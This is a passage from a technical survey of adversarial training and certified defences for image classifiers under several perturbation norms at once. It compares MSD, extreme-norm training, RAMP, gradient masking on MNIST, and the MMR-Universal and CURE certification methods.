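They also ranked ten leading L-infinity defences twice, by accuracy under composed attacks and by accuracy under AutoAttack. The rank correlation was only 0.36 to 0.38, although ten models are too few for a precise estimate. *CARBEN* (2022) turned the comparison into a public leaderboard, and *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations* (2023) extended the search to attack sequences of different lengths.

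Some combinations are much easier to resist. *TSS* (2020) proves that a classifier keeps the right label under every permitted combination of brightness and contrast changes for 97.6% of pictures in MNIST, 82.4% in CIFAR-10 and 61.4% in ImageNet. An attacker who changes brightness and contrast controls only two numbers, whereas one who adds pixel noise to a CIFAR-10 picture controls 3,072.

Standard benchmarks still mostly omit combinations. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of image corruption one at a time, so it cannot capture how they interact, as *TESTNAV* (2026) points out.

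## The case that training methods cause much of the loss

If two training methods give the same network very different union accuracies on the same images and perturbation budgets, the training method must be causing the lower accuracy. Several experiments since 2019 have found such differences, and in most of them a change of method that takes little extra compute recovers much of the lost robustness.

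### Multi steepest descent

The max and avg strategies run each norm's attack separately from start to finish. Maini and colleagues argue that a separate attack can't use the extra room that the other norm balls provide. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), works like ordinary PGD training, except that the attack chooses a norm again at every step:

1. Take one step in each norm's own direction, which gives three candidates.
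2. Move any candidate that has left its own norm ball back to the nearest point inside.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and discard the other two.

Suppose the gradient for four pixels is again (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.5), with step sizes of 0.05 for L-infinity, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for L1. The steps raise the loss by roughly 0.085, 0.100 and 0.120, so MSD keeps the L1 step. If the L1 step size were 0.1, that step would raise the loss by 0.080, and MSD would keep the L2 step. Changing the step sizes therefore shifts training towards one norm or another. Every candidate ends inside one of the three balls, so MSD trains against their union and not against mixtures of norms.

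Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity (about 7.7/255), 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. On the first 1,000 test images, union accuracy was 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for the avg strategy and 34.9% for the max strategy. The max strategy did worse than the avg strategy even though it targets union accuracy directly and the avg strategy doesn't. On MNIST, the max strategy exceeded 40% union accuracy in only 10% of the training configurations they tried, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of them.

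Croce and Hein later tested the original MSD network with stronger attacks and found a union accuracy of 41.4% instead of 47.0%, which reduced MSD's lead. They also retrained a ResNet-18 with their own recipe, which included a smoother activation function, and got 43.9% with MSD and 44.0% with the max strategy. MSD no longer had an advantage, but the max strategy scored about nine points higher than Maini and colleagues' version despite the stronger attacks. The rest of the recipe evidently mattered more than the rule for combining norms. This supports the view that training causes much of the loss, though it weakens the case for MSD in particular.

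### One norm per batch

MSD takes about twice as long as training against a single norm, and the max and avg strategies take about three times as long. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, reduced the training time by picking one norm at random for each batch of training images and attacking the whole batch under that norm. Over many batches, the network is still trained against every norm.

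On CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of about 7.8, random sampling alone gave a wide ResNet a union accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 34.1% for the avg strategy and 39.7% for the max strategy. Madaan and colleagues then made two additions:

- A consistency penalty discourages the network from giving different class probabilities for the unaltered picture, the attacked picture and a noisy copy. With random noise in the copy, union accuracy rose to 40.6%.
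- A second network learns to generate more useful noise. The classifier first makes a trial update on the noisy pictures, and the generator then changes its noise so that such an update lowers the classifier's loss under attack. Union accuracy rose to 41.4%.

The additions recovered 6.4 points with the same architecture, data and budgets, and the full method took about half as long as the max strategy. In Croce and Hein's later experiments with an L1 budget of 12, however, random sampling alone reached 45.7% and the full method only 43.3%. They ran the full method with its original code but gave random sampling a different loss and a different attack, so here too the rest of the training setup could outweigh the additions. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses random sampling, drawing one norm per batch to compare optimisers.

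Croce and Hein's own method, extreme-norm training, leaves out L2 attacks because a model robust to L1 and L-infinity should already have most of the L2 robustness it needs. It attacks each batch under one of the two remaining norms and favours the one that currently causes more errors. The probability of choosing L-infinity is

$$P(L_\infty)=\frac{e_\infty}{e_1+e_\infty}$$

where e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the network's training errors under the two attacks. If the network currently fails on 60% of pictures under L-infinity and 40% under L1, it trains on L-infinity attacks 60% of the time. The errors come from attacks that training runs anyway, so tracking them costs almost nothing.

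The other methods' training records support leaving out L2. Croce and Hein logged which attack caused the highest loss under the max strategy, and it was almost never L2. L-infinity caused the highest loss three to four times as often as L1.

Extreme-norm training fails when the L2 budget is too large for L1 and L-infinity training to cover. When Jiang and Singh raised that budget from 0.5 to 1.5 and trained ResNet-18s from scratch, extreme-norm training reached a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for the max strategy. A network of this size could therefore do at least ten points better on the same data, so the choice of training attacks caused the loss.

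### Three epochs of fine-tuning

In Croce and Hein's most direct comparison, every method starts from the same ResNet-18, trained only against L-infinity, and fine-tunes it for three epochs at the usual budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs, and the last column gives the training time per epoch.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds |
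|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only (start) | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| Random sampling | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Avg strategy | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Max strategy | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| Extreme-norm | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

In three epochs, compared with 80 for full training, every method raises union accuracy from 7.7% to between 41% and 43%. The no-trade-off benchmark is 48.1%, so this removes more than 80% of the original 40-point shortfall. A little training can therefore remove most of the L-infinity specialist's weakness under L1. That part existed because the network had never trained on L1 changes. A conflict in the data can explain at most the shortfall that remains after joint training.

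That remaining part includes a loss of 3 to 5 points under L-infinity, which appears with every method. Croce and Hein also ran a longer extreme-norm fine-tuning of 15 epochs. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose to 84.6%, above the starting network's, and L1 accuracy rose to 52.1%, but L-infinity accuracy was 44.9%, still 3.2 points below the starting network's. Lower accuracy on unaltered pictures therefore can't explain the L-infinity loss.

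The quick repair depends on how robust the network already is. When Croce and Hein applied three epochs of extreme-norm training to an ordinary network, its union accuracy reached only 29.8%. Fifteen epochs raised it to 40.0%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.4% to 76.0%.

On ImageNet, one epoch of extreme-norm training raised the union accuracy of an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7%, while its L-infinity accuracy fell from 29.8% to 27.3%. After one epoch of training against L1 alone, the same starting network reached 27.4% L1 accuracy, the lowest of the specialists' scores at these budgets. The jointly trained network's union accuracy was 5.7 points below that score.

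### RAMP

Jiang and Singh designed RAMP to limit the robustness lost during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 on L1 attacks alone. After one epoch, its L-infinity accuracy had dropped sharply, even on the training images. Extreme-norm training caused a smaller but still substantial drop.

RAMP focuses on the two norms that conflict most, which are L-infinity and L1 at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets. Jiang and Singh say they choose this pair based on the volumes of the norm balls, but by the standard formulas the L2 ball is larger than the L1 ball at these budgets. The poor transfer between L-infinity and L1 training is a better reason for the choice.

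Fine-tuning with RAMP works as follows:

1. Attack each picture under both norms and record the class probabilities that the network outputs for each altered version.
2. Select the pictures that the network still labels correctly under the L-infinity attack.
3. For these pictures, penalise the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so that the output under the L1 attack moves towards the correct output under the L-infinity attack.
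4. Add the loss of the max strategy for these two norms.

The combined loss is

$$L = L_{\max}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\ \text{correct under}\ L_\infty}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\infty(x_i)\,\|\,p_1(x_i)\big)$$

where n_c is the number of selected pictures, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.7 under the L-infinity attack and 0.2 under the L1 attack, the penalty is large. A picture that already fails under L-infinity adds no penalty, because its output would be a bad example to copy.

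When training from scratch, RAMP also uses ordinary training, through gradient projection. In each epoch it trains two copies of the network from the same starting weights, one on unaltered pictures and the other on attacked ones. For each layer, it then computes the cosine of the angle between the two copies' changes. If the cosine is negative, the two kinds of training conflict in that layer, and RAMP discards the ordinary change. Otherwise it multiplies the ordinary change by the cosine and averages the result with the adversarial change. With a cosine of 0.3, for example, the layer moves by half the adversarial change plus 0.15 times the ordinary change.

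Jiang and Singh report that after one epoch of fine-tuning, union robustness on training images was 28% higher with RAMP than with L1 fine-tuning and 14% higher than with extreme-norm training. On test images after three epochs, RAMP's union accuracy was 43.1%, only 0.9 points above extreme-norm training. Its accuracy under L-infinity, the original norm, was 45.4%, so the loss under that norm shrank to 2.7 points. With 15 epochs, RAMP's union accuracy rose to 44.9%.

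RAMP's gradient projection also helped a ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity alone, raising its L-infinity accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%, so part of the method's benefit is unrelated to any conflict between norms. Such an improvement raises the accuracy of both the single-norm specialist and the joint model, so the gap between them need not shrink.

### Training with a single attack step

The methods above usually take ten attack steps per network update. In *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models* (2022), Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi used one. They also applied their method to L1 alone, producing what they describe as the first L1-robust model trained solely on single-step attacks.

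The supplementary material gives accuracies for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, which needs no gradients. These accuracies are not union accuracies, and stronger attacks would probably lower them.

| Training | Attack steps | Unaltered pictures | L1 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only, standard | 10 | 87.1 | 71.8 | 40.8 |
| L1 only, single-step | 1 | 81.7 | 65.2 | 48.5 |
| Several norms, single-step | 1 | 80.3 | 60.1 | 53.8 |

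Of the two single-step networks, the one trained against several norms scored 5.3 points higher under L-infinity and 5.1 points lower under L1. Single-step training took much less computation, but the trade-off between the norms remained.

### Joint models and the weakest specialist

For ResNet-18s trained from scratch, the L-infinity specialist is the weakest, so the union benchmark is again 48.1%. The table combines Croce and Hein's results with RAMP's best result, all in per cent. The fourth column shows the mean of the accuracies under L-infinity and L1, and the last shows each method's distance from 48.1%.

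| Training | L-infinity | L1 | Mean of the two | Union | Union gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (benchmark) | 48.1 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 48.1 | 0 |
| Avg strategy | 40.8 | 52.1 | 46.5 | 40.1 | 8.0 |
| Random sampling | 40.7 | 54.0 | 47.4 | 40.4 | 7.7 |
| Extreme-norm | 43.0 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 42.4 | 5.7 |
| MSD | 44.9 | 49.5 | 47.2 | 43.9 | 4.2 |
| Max strategy | 45.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 | 44.0 | 4.1 |
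| RAMP | 46.0 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 44.6 | 3.5 |

Training with RAMP instead of the avg strategy cuts the union gap from 8.0 points to 3.5, so by this measure, training methods account for much of the loss.

The means in the fourth column are less favourable. They all lie between 46.5% and 48.0%, about 6 to 7 points below the specialists, even though the methods differ by more than 5 points under L-infinity and under L1. Methods with higher L-infinity accuracy tend to have lower L1 accuracy. The gains in union accuracy come mostly from shifting robustness to L-infinity, the harder norm, and very little from increasing overall robustness.

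The starting point of fine-tuning has a similar effect. After three epochs of extreme-norm training, a network that started as an L-infinity specialist had 44.3% accuracy under L-infinity and 48.7% under L1. One that started as an L1 specialist had 40.5% and 55.3%. Neither network is better under both norms, which is what we would expect if both were near a common limit. This doesn't show that the data impose the limit, because the networks also share an architecture, a training set and a basic procedure.

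The limit also depends on the budgets. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned ResNet-18s with the L-infinity budget reduced to 2/255 and the L1 and L2 budgets unchanged. Union accuracy was 60.1% with RAMP and 60.0% with the max strategy. L1 was the hardest norm in this setting, and Croce and Hein's L1 specialist had reached 59.5% at the same L1 budget. The joint models therefore had no measurable union gap, although neither ball contains the other at these budgets. They may still have lost some robustness under L-infinity or L2 that union accuracy would not show.

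Some newer papers report results that can't extend the comparison at the usual budgets. *Generalist++* (2025) retrains MSD, extreme-norm training and RAMP, but it defines union robustness as the average of L-infinity and L2 accuracy, so weakness under L1 doesn't lower the score. Jin and colleagues report reaching the 2026 record by adding to RAMP their regulariser, which is based on the second-order statistics of the weights. At their two sets of budgets, RAMP alone had reached 59.1% and 37.1% when trained from scratch. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) still uses MSD as a baseline, and its mixture of experts beats MSD by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

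### Differences between methods and between runs

Many of the reported improvements are small, so variation between runs of the same method matters. For the ResNet-18s trained from scratch, the standard deviation of union accuracy is 0.6 to 0.8 points over three to five runs. MSD, the max strategy and RAMP beat random sampling and the avg strategy by about 4 points, which is far more than that. RAMP beats the max strategy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. This lead also depends on RAMP's penalty strength λ, since RAMP scored 44.0% at another setting, the same as the max strategy.

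Fine-tuning results vary less between runs. RAMP's 43.1% and MSD's 42.6% each have a standard deviation of 0.2 over five runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. But all of a method's runs started from one L-infinity network, so the standard deviations don't include variation from training that network. Jiang and Singh also took the figures for the other methods from Croce and Hein instead of running every method under the same conditions.

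Copied baselines can be misleading, because two groups can get different results from the same method. On a wide ResNet, Croce and Hein reported a union accuracy of 46.4% for extreme-norm training, while Jiang and Singh's version reached 44.0%. RAMP reached 45.8%, which is above Jiang and Singh's figure but below Croce and Hein's. It is also below the 47.4% that Croce and Hein had reported for the max strategy on the same architecture.

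The discrepancy is larger on ImageNet. For the ResNet-50 described above, Croce and Hein reported 21.7% after one epoch of extreme-norm training, using only part of the AutoAttack suite. Jiang and Singh used the full suite and measured 17.8% for the same method and 20.9% for RAMP. RAMP's 3.1-point improvement is smaller than the 3.9-point difference between the two groups' results for extreme-norm training.

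The remaining union gap is well above the variation between runs. On the ResNet-18, RAMP's 3.5-point gap is almost six times its standard deviation. On the wide ResNet, the L-infinity specialist reached 52.0% and the best joint model 47.4%, a gap of 4.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.8. But neither gap is much larger than the difference that a change of training recipe or research group can make.

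## Whether gradient masking explains the loss, and what certified training shows

Every robust accuracy reported so far depends on a search for harmful changes. If the search fails during testing, a network looks more robust than it is. If it fails during training, the network doesn't learn to withstand the changes that the search missed, and stronger tests reveal a loss that better training might have avoided. Gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't lead the search to adversarial examples, can cause both failures. MNIST is the clearest case, because joint training lost far more robustness there than on CIFAR-10.

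### The MNIST failure

Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks with budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. The table gives accuracies in per cent under the worst of several attacks for each norm.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
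| L1 only | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| L2 only | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| All three, avg strategy | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 |
| All three, max strategy | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |

The weakest specialist reaches 71.8%, so the better joint model falls 19.4 points short of the union benchmark, compared with 5.1 points on CIFAR-10. This joint model also loses more than 15 points under each norm separately.

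### Thresholds near 0.3 and 0.7

Tramèr and Boneh traced part of this loss to the first layer of the L-infinity specialist. Almost all of its filters have very small weights. Three filters have a single large weight each, which turns them into thresholds on individual pixels. In the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, they are approximately

$$\text{ReLU}\big(0.6\,(x-0.3)\big),\qquad \text{ReLU}\big(1.34\,(x-0.3)\big),\qquad \text{ReLU}\big(0.86\,(x-0.7)\big)$$

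where x is the pixel's value. Most MNIST pixels are either black (0) or white (1). L-infinity noise of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, where all three filters still output zero. It can lower a white pixel only to 0.7, which is still well above the lower threshold. The noise therefore never switches a filter from inactive to active or back. The loss stays smooth, though flat, and PGD can search it.

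L1 and L2 attackers can cross the thresholds, since an L1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten black pixels white and an L2 budget of 2 is enough for four. Turning one pixel white raises the output of the middle filter from 0 to 0.94. But the loss rises in sudden steps, and the filter's gradient is zero for every pixel value below 0.3, so PGD, which follows gradients, has no information about which black pixels to brighten.

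### Attacks without gradients

Some attacks need only the network's output label. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from a misclassified picture and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Because such attacks use less information than PGD, they should normally be weaker. Tramèr and Boneh compared them with gradient-based attacks on the same networks, using the Boundary Attack for L2 and a similar method, the Pointwise Attack, for L1.

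| Training | L2, PGD | L2, gradient-free | L1, gradient-based | L1, gradient-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 72.1 |
| L-infinity only | 78.1 | 14.0 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| L1 only | 53.0 | 69.7 | 78.6 | 91.6 |
| L2 only | 74.7 | 81.7 | 70.4 | 89.7 |
| All three, avg strategy | 77.7 | 64.6 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| All three, max strategy | 75.7 | 59.7 | 72.1 | 69.6 |

On the ordinary network and on the L1 and L2 specialists, the gradient-free attacks are weaker, as expected. On the L-infinity specialist they are far stronger, and accuracy under L2 attacks drops from 78.1% to 14.0%. The joint models show a milder reversal under L2. For two sample pictures, Tramèr and Boneh also plotted the loss along the directions found by PGD and by the gradient-free attack. The directions were perpendicular, and the loss had the sharp steps that the thresholds would produce.

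The table also shows how masking steers training away from real robustness. Under L2 PGD, the attack used to train the L2 specialist, that model scores only 74.7%, while the L-infinity specialist scores 78.1% because of its thresholds. The L2 specialist is therefore a worse solution to its own training problem, yet it held up much better against other attacks. In joint training, the thresholds help against L-infinity noise and also lower the measured L1 and L2 losses, which leaves little training signal to make the model robust to L1 and L2 changes.

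Gradient masking doesn't account for the whole MNIST loss. The max model's accuracy under L-infinity attacks is 19.4 points below the specialist's, and PGD works well for that norm. The gradient-free L-infinity attack was much weaker, leaving the max model with 98.5% accuracy.

### Multi steepest descent on MNIST

Maini and colleagues used multi steepest descent (MSD), which picks the most damaging norm at every attack step, to train MNIST networks at the same budgets. The first row gives each specialist's accuracy under its own norm.

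| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists (benchmark) | 90.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 69.2 |
| Avg strategy | 65.2 | 60.1 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
| Max strategy | 51.0 | 61.9 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| MSD | 62.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 58.4 |

MSD's union accuracy is 16.3 points higher than the max strategy's, a gain that closes 60% of the gap to the benchmark. Maini and colleagues also had to adjust the older strategies. They stopped training with the max strategy after four epochs because further training favoured L-infinity, and they raised the avg strategy's L1 training budget to 12.

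Much of MSD's advantage seems to come from less masking. The avg model keeps 66.5% accuracy under L1 PGD but only 45.4% under the Pointwise Attack. The MSD model has almost the same accuracy under both, at 70.4% and 70.7%. Its first layer also contains fewer threshold filters. This is a correlation, but it fits the mechanism Tramèr and Boneh describe.

The MSD model is still 10.8 points below the union benchmark. It loses 1.3 points under L2, 5.0 under L1 and 27.6 under L-infinity, so with less masking, most of the loss is under the norm that the thresholds protect against. Better training considerably reduced the MNIST failure, but it did not show that one network can match all three specialists.

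In a separate comparison, Maini and colleagues report a union accuracy of 65.2% for MSD, versus the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh had published. They also report higher L-infinity and L1 accuracies for MSD there than in their main results, so the main results' union accuracy of 58.4% is the more cautious figure.

### Stronger L1 attacks

Weak L1 attacks can also distort results without any masking. PGD's L1 step changes one value at a time, so 20 steps alter at most 20 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The faster L1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh designed, sparse L1 descent (SLIDE), has four steps:

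1. Compute the gradient and find a chosen percentile q of its absolute values.
2. Select every value whose gradient reaches that percentile, leaving out those already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range.
3. Move the selected values by equal amounts in the directions that raise the loss, so that the amounts add up to the step size.
4. If the total change exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest point in the L1 ball.

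With q at 99%, each step changes about 31 values. On ordinary networks, SLIDE with a suitable q raised the loss far more than PGD did. It also beat the L1 attack that Kang and colleagues had proposed for their transfer experiments, so some of their L1 accuracies may be too high. During training, a fixed q led to overfitting, so Tramèr and Boneh drew q at random between 80% and 99.5%. Each step could then change between about 15 and 614 values.

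SLIDE can still waste part of its budget. If it adds 0.5 to a pixel value of 0.9, only 0.1 has an effect, because the value can't exceed 1. In 2021, Croce and Hein extended AutoAttack to L1 with an attack that accounts for the L1 budget and the range of pixel values together. It also adjusts the number of altered values as it runs. The suite includes the gradient-free Square Attack as well.

Stronger attacks have mostly lowered estimates of joint robustness, as when Croce and Hein retested the MSD network on CIFAR-10. A stronger attack can't raise any model's accuracy, so it narrows the measured trade-off only if it lowers the specialists' accuracy more than the joint model's.

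Joint training can appear to improve robustness when the specialist it is compared with masks its gradients. The CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained against L1 alone kept 69.1% accuracy under L1 PGD but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. With all L1 attacks combined, it kept 7.9%, while their jointly trained MSD model kept 53.0%, an apparent gain of 45 points. Croce and Hein's L1 specialist later reached 59.5% at the same budget, so the apparent gain came from comparing MSD with a failed specialist.

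Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks show no such warning sign. Their max model kept 63.1% accuracy under SLIDE and 83.4% under the Pointwise Attack, so SLIDE, the gradient-based attack, was much stronger. Gradient masking under L1 attacks is therefore unlikely to have caused their 5.1-point gap.

### Certificates and MMR-Universal

Certification proves that no change within the perturbation budget alters the label, whereas a better attack might succeed where one has failed. Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures with such a proof, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and gradient masking can't inflate it.

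Croce and Hein built the first networks with useful certificates for L1, L2 and L-infinity together. Their method, MMR-Universal, measures how far an image is from the edges of its linear region in a ReLU network and from the decision boundaries. If all these edges and boundaries lie outside an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball around the image, the label can't change anywhere in the convex hull of the two balls, so the guarantee covers every norm in between.

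Training pushes the edges and boundaries away with a penalty. For an edge or boundary at distances d₁ and d∞, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_1}{\gamma_1}\Big)+\lambda_\infty\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_\infty}{\gamma_\infty}\Big)$$

where γ₁ and γ∞ are the target distances and λ₁ and λ∞ set the weight of each norm. With γ₁ = 1 and λ₁ = 3, an edge at an L1 distance of 0.4 adds 1.8 to the loss, and an edge beyond 1 adds nothing. The penalty covers many nearby edges at once, because moving only the closest one enlarges the region slowly.

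The table shows MMR-Universal's union accuracy in per cent. The true value lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

| Data | Certified union | Union under attack | Best certified union, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.2 | 87.6 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 47.1 | 56.5 | 13.2 |
| Traffic signs | 47.6 | 48.4 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 2.0 |

The perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 are small, at 2/255 for L-infinity, 0.1 for L2 and 2 for L1. Training for certificates with MMR-Universal also lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 76.7% with ordinary training to 53.0%.

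### Interval bound propagation

CURE, Jiang and colleagues' multi-norm training framework, uses interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP gives every input value a lower and an upper limit, then computes limits for each unit in the network, layer by layer. This proves robustness for that input if the lower limit of the correct class's score is above the upper limit of every other class's score.

IBP is fast, but it treats the bounds on each unit as independent. Consider two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.3 and L-infinity noise of up to 0.1. Two hidden units compute their sum and their difference, which range from 0.9 to 1.3 and from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose the correct class wins whenever the sum minus the difference exceeds 0.3. This quantity is always twice the second pixel, so it is at least 0.4 and the label is safe. IBP subtracts the largest difference from the smallest sum, gets 0.2, and can't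 certify the image.

Training with IBP makes the limits tighter by minimising the loss

$$L_{\text{IBP}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y} e^{\,\overline{o}_i-\underline{o}_y}\Big)$$

where $\overline{o}_i$ is the upper limit of a wrong class's score and $\underline{o}_y$ is the lower limit of the correct one. Limits over the whole norm ball are often too loose for good accuracy. Jiang and colleagues therefore follow an earlier method, SABR, which finds an adversarial example and propagates only a small box around it. This gives up the guarantee during training, so a separate, more precise verifier certifies the finished network.

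### CURE's training methods

CURE trains against L-infinity and L2 perturbations and is also tested against L1. Its basic versions resemble the joint strategies from adversarial training. CURE-Joint adds the IBP losses for the two norms, CURE-Max uses the larger of the two losses, and CURE-Random trains on half of each batch against one norm and the other half against the other.

CURE-Scratch starts from the max loss and adds bound alignment, which works much like RAMP's penalty:

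1. For each picture, compute how far the upper limit of every wrong class is above or below the lower limit of the correct class, once for each norm.
2. Convert each norm's differences into a set of shares that add up to 1.
3. Select the pictures that IBP already certifies under one of the norms.
4. For these pictures, penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares.

The aim is to keep certificates under one norm while gaining them under the other. CURE-Scratch also uses RAMP's gradient projection to retain useful parts of ordinary training. CURE-Finetune applies bound alignment to a network already trained for L-infinity certificates and runs for a fifth as many epochs.

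### CURE's certified results

On CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues used a seven-layer network and budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 1 for L1, which is much smaller than the usual L1 budget of 12. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent on 1,000 images.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
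| L2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 56.5 | 0.0 |
| CURE-Joint | 51.3 | 23.9 | 38.6 | 34.0 | 21.4 |
| CURE-Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 16.8 |
| CURE-Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 29.3 |

Each of the two specialist models has little certified robustness to the perturbation type the other was trained on. CURE-Finetune has the highest union accuracy, though it is still 7.0 points below the 36.3% benchmark, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 11.6 points lower than the L-infinity specialist's.

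The figures in CURE's abstract, 32.0% for MNIST, 25.8% for CIFAR-10 and 10.6% for TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), are percentage-point gains in union accuracy over the L-infinity specialist, not union accuracies. The best union accuracies are 70.5% on MNIST (up from 38.5%), 29.3% on CIFAR-10 (up from 3.5%) and 23.5% on TinyImageNet (up from 12.9%). The TinyImageNet test used only 170 images, and CURE-Random had the best result there, so that result is not evidence for bound alignment.

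The CIFAR-10 results do support bound alignment. Adding it to CURE-Max raised union accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%, and gradient projection raised it further to 26.3%. Together they added 8.6 points under L2 and 10.4 under L1 without reducing L-infinity accuracy. The adversarial training methods compared earlier mostly gained robustness under one norm while losing it under another, but this combination brought a gain under all three. Despite bound alignment's name, little of the gain in union accuracy comes from better alignment of failures. By the union-error identity, alignment error fell only from 2.7 to 1.8 points, and the rest of the gain came from higher accuracy under L2, the harder norm.

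The conflict almost disappears at smaller budgets. With budgets of 2/255 for L-infinity, 0.25 for L2 and 0.5 for L1, the L-infinity specialist has a certified union accuracy of 60.3% on CIFAR-10, and CURE-Scratch reaches 61.2%. On CIFAR-100, at the same budgets, CURE-Scratch's union accuracy of 30.4% exceeds the L-infinity specialist's 26.4% under L-infinity alone. That specialist is a poor benchmark because its accuracy was evidently well below the best achievable.

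Joint training also improved certified accuracy against changes outside the norm balls. CURE-Joint averaged 34.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three sets of transformations, including rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 28.1% for the L-infinity specialist and 12.2% for the L2 specialist. Transfer in the other direction was weak, as networks trained for certificates against such transformations reached at most 21.5% union accuracy across the three norms at the smaller budgets.

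### Loose bounds

A certificate may be missing only because the proof method is too imprecise, even when no adversarial example exists. This imprecision can itself create an apparent trade-off.

Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for L-infinity certificates, using an L2 budget of 0.3. L2 attacks raised its error only to 2.8%, but the verifier could not certify any test image for L2, so the true L2 robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 97.2%. On an ordinary MNIST network, every L2 adversarial example they found also lay inside the L-infinity ball, so one would expect L-infinity robustness to help a great deal against L2 attacks.

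The verification tools bias comparisons between norms. Croce and Hein used a more exact method for L-infinity that was too slow for L1 and L2, so their L-infinity certificates are tighter. Jiang and colleagues likewise describe L1 certification as looser and its tools as less mature.

Boxes also fit L2 balls badly. The smallest box around an L2 ball of radius 0.5 in a CIFAR-10 image has corners at an L2 distance of 27.7 from the center, about 55 times the budget. CURE avoids such boxes in training by shrinking its L2 boxes to 0.001% of the budget, compared with 70% for L-infinity at the larger CIFAR-10 budgets. The L2 specialist therefore gets almost no training in keeping its limits tight over a wide box, which may contribute to its 0.0% certified accuracy under L-infinity.

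At the same L-infinity and L2 budgets, accuracy measured with attacks is much higher than certified accuracy. Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 trained against L-infinity kept 59.7% accuracy under L2 attacks, while CURE's L-infinity specialist has a certified L2 accuracy of 6.0%. Croce and Hein's L2 specialist kept 27.3% under L-infinity attacks, while CURE's has a certified L-infinity accuracy of 0.0%. The networks and training methods differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from loose certified bounds, but the certified figures alone probably exaggerate the conflict between L-infinity and L2 robustness.

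The problem disappears where certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are nearly equal, as they are for several of Croce and Hein's L-infinity results. Croce and Hein also trained networks with the same kind of penalty for L-infinity alone. The ranges below run from certified accuracy to accuracy under L-infinity attacks, in per cent.

| Data | Penalty for L-infinity only | MMR-Universal |
|---|---|---|
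| MNIST | 94.0 | 87.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.4–66.8 | 55.7–56.5 |
| Traffic signs | 50.4–50.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.0–42.3 | 36.2 |

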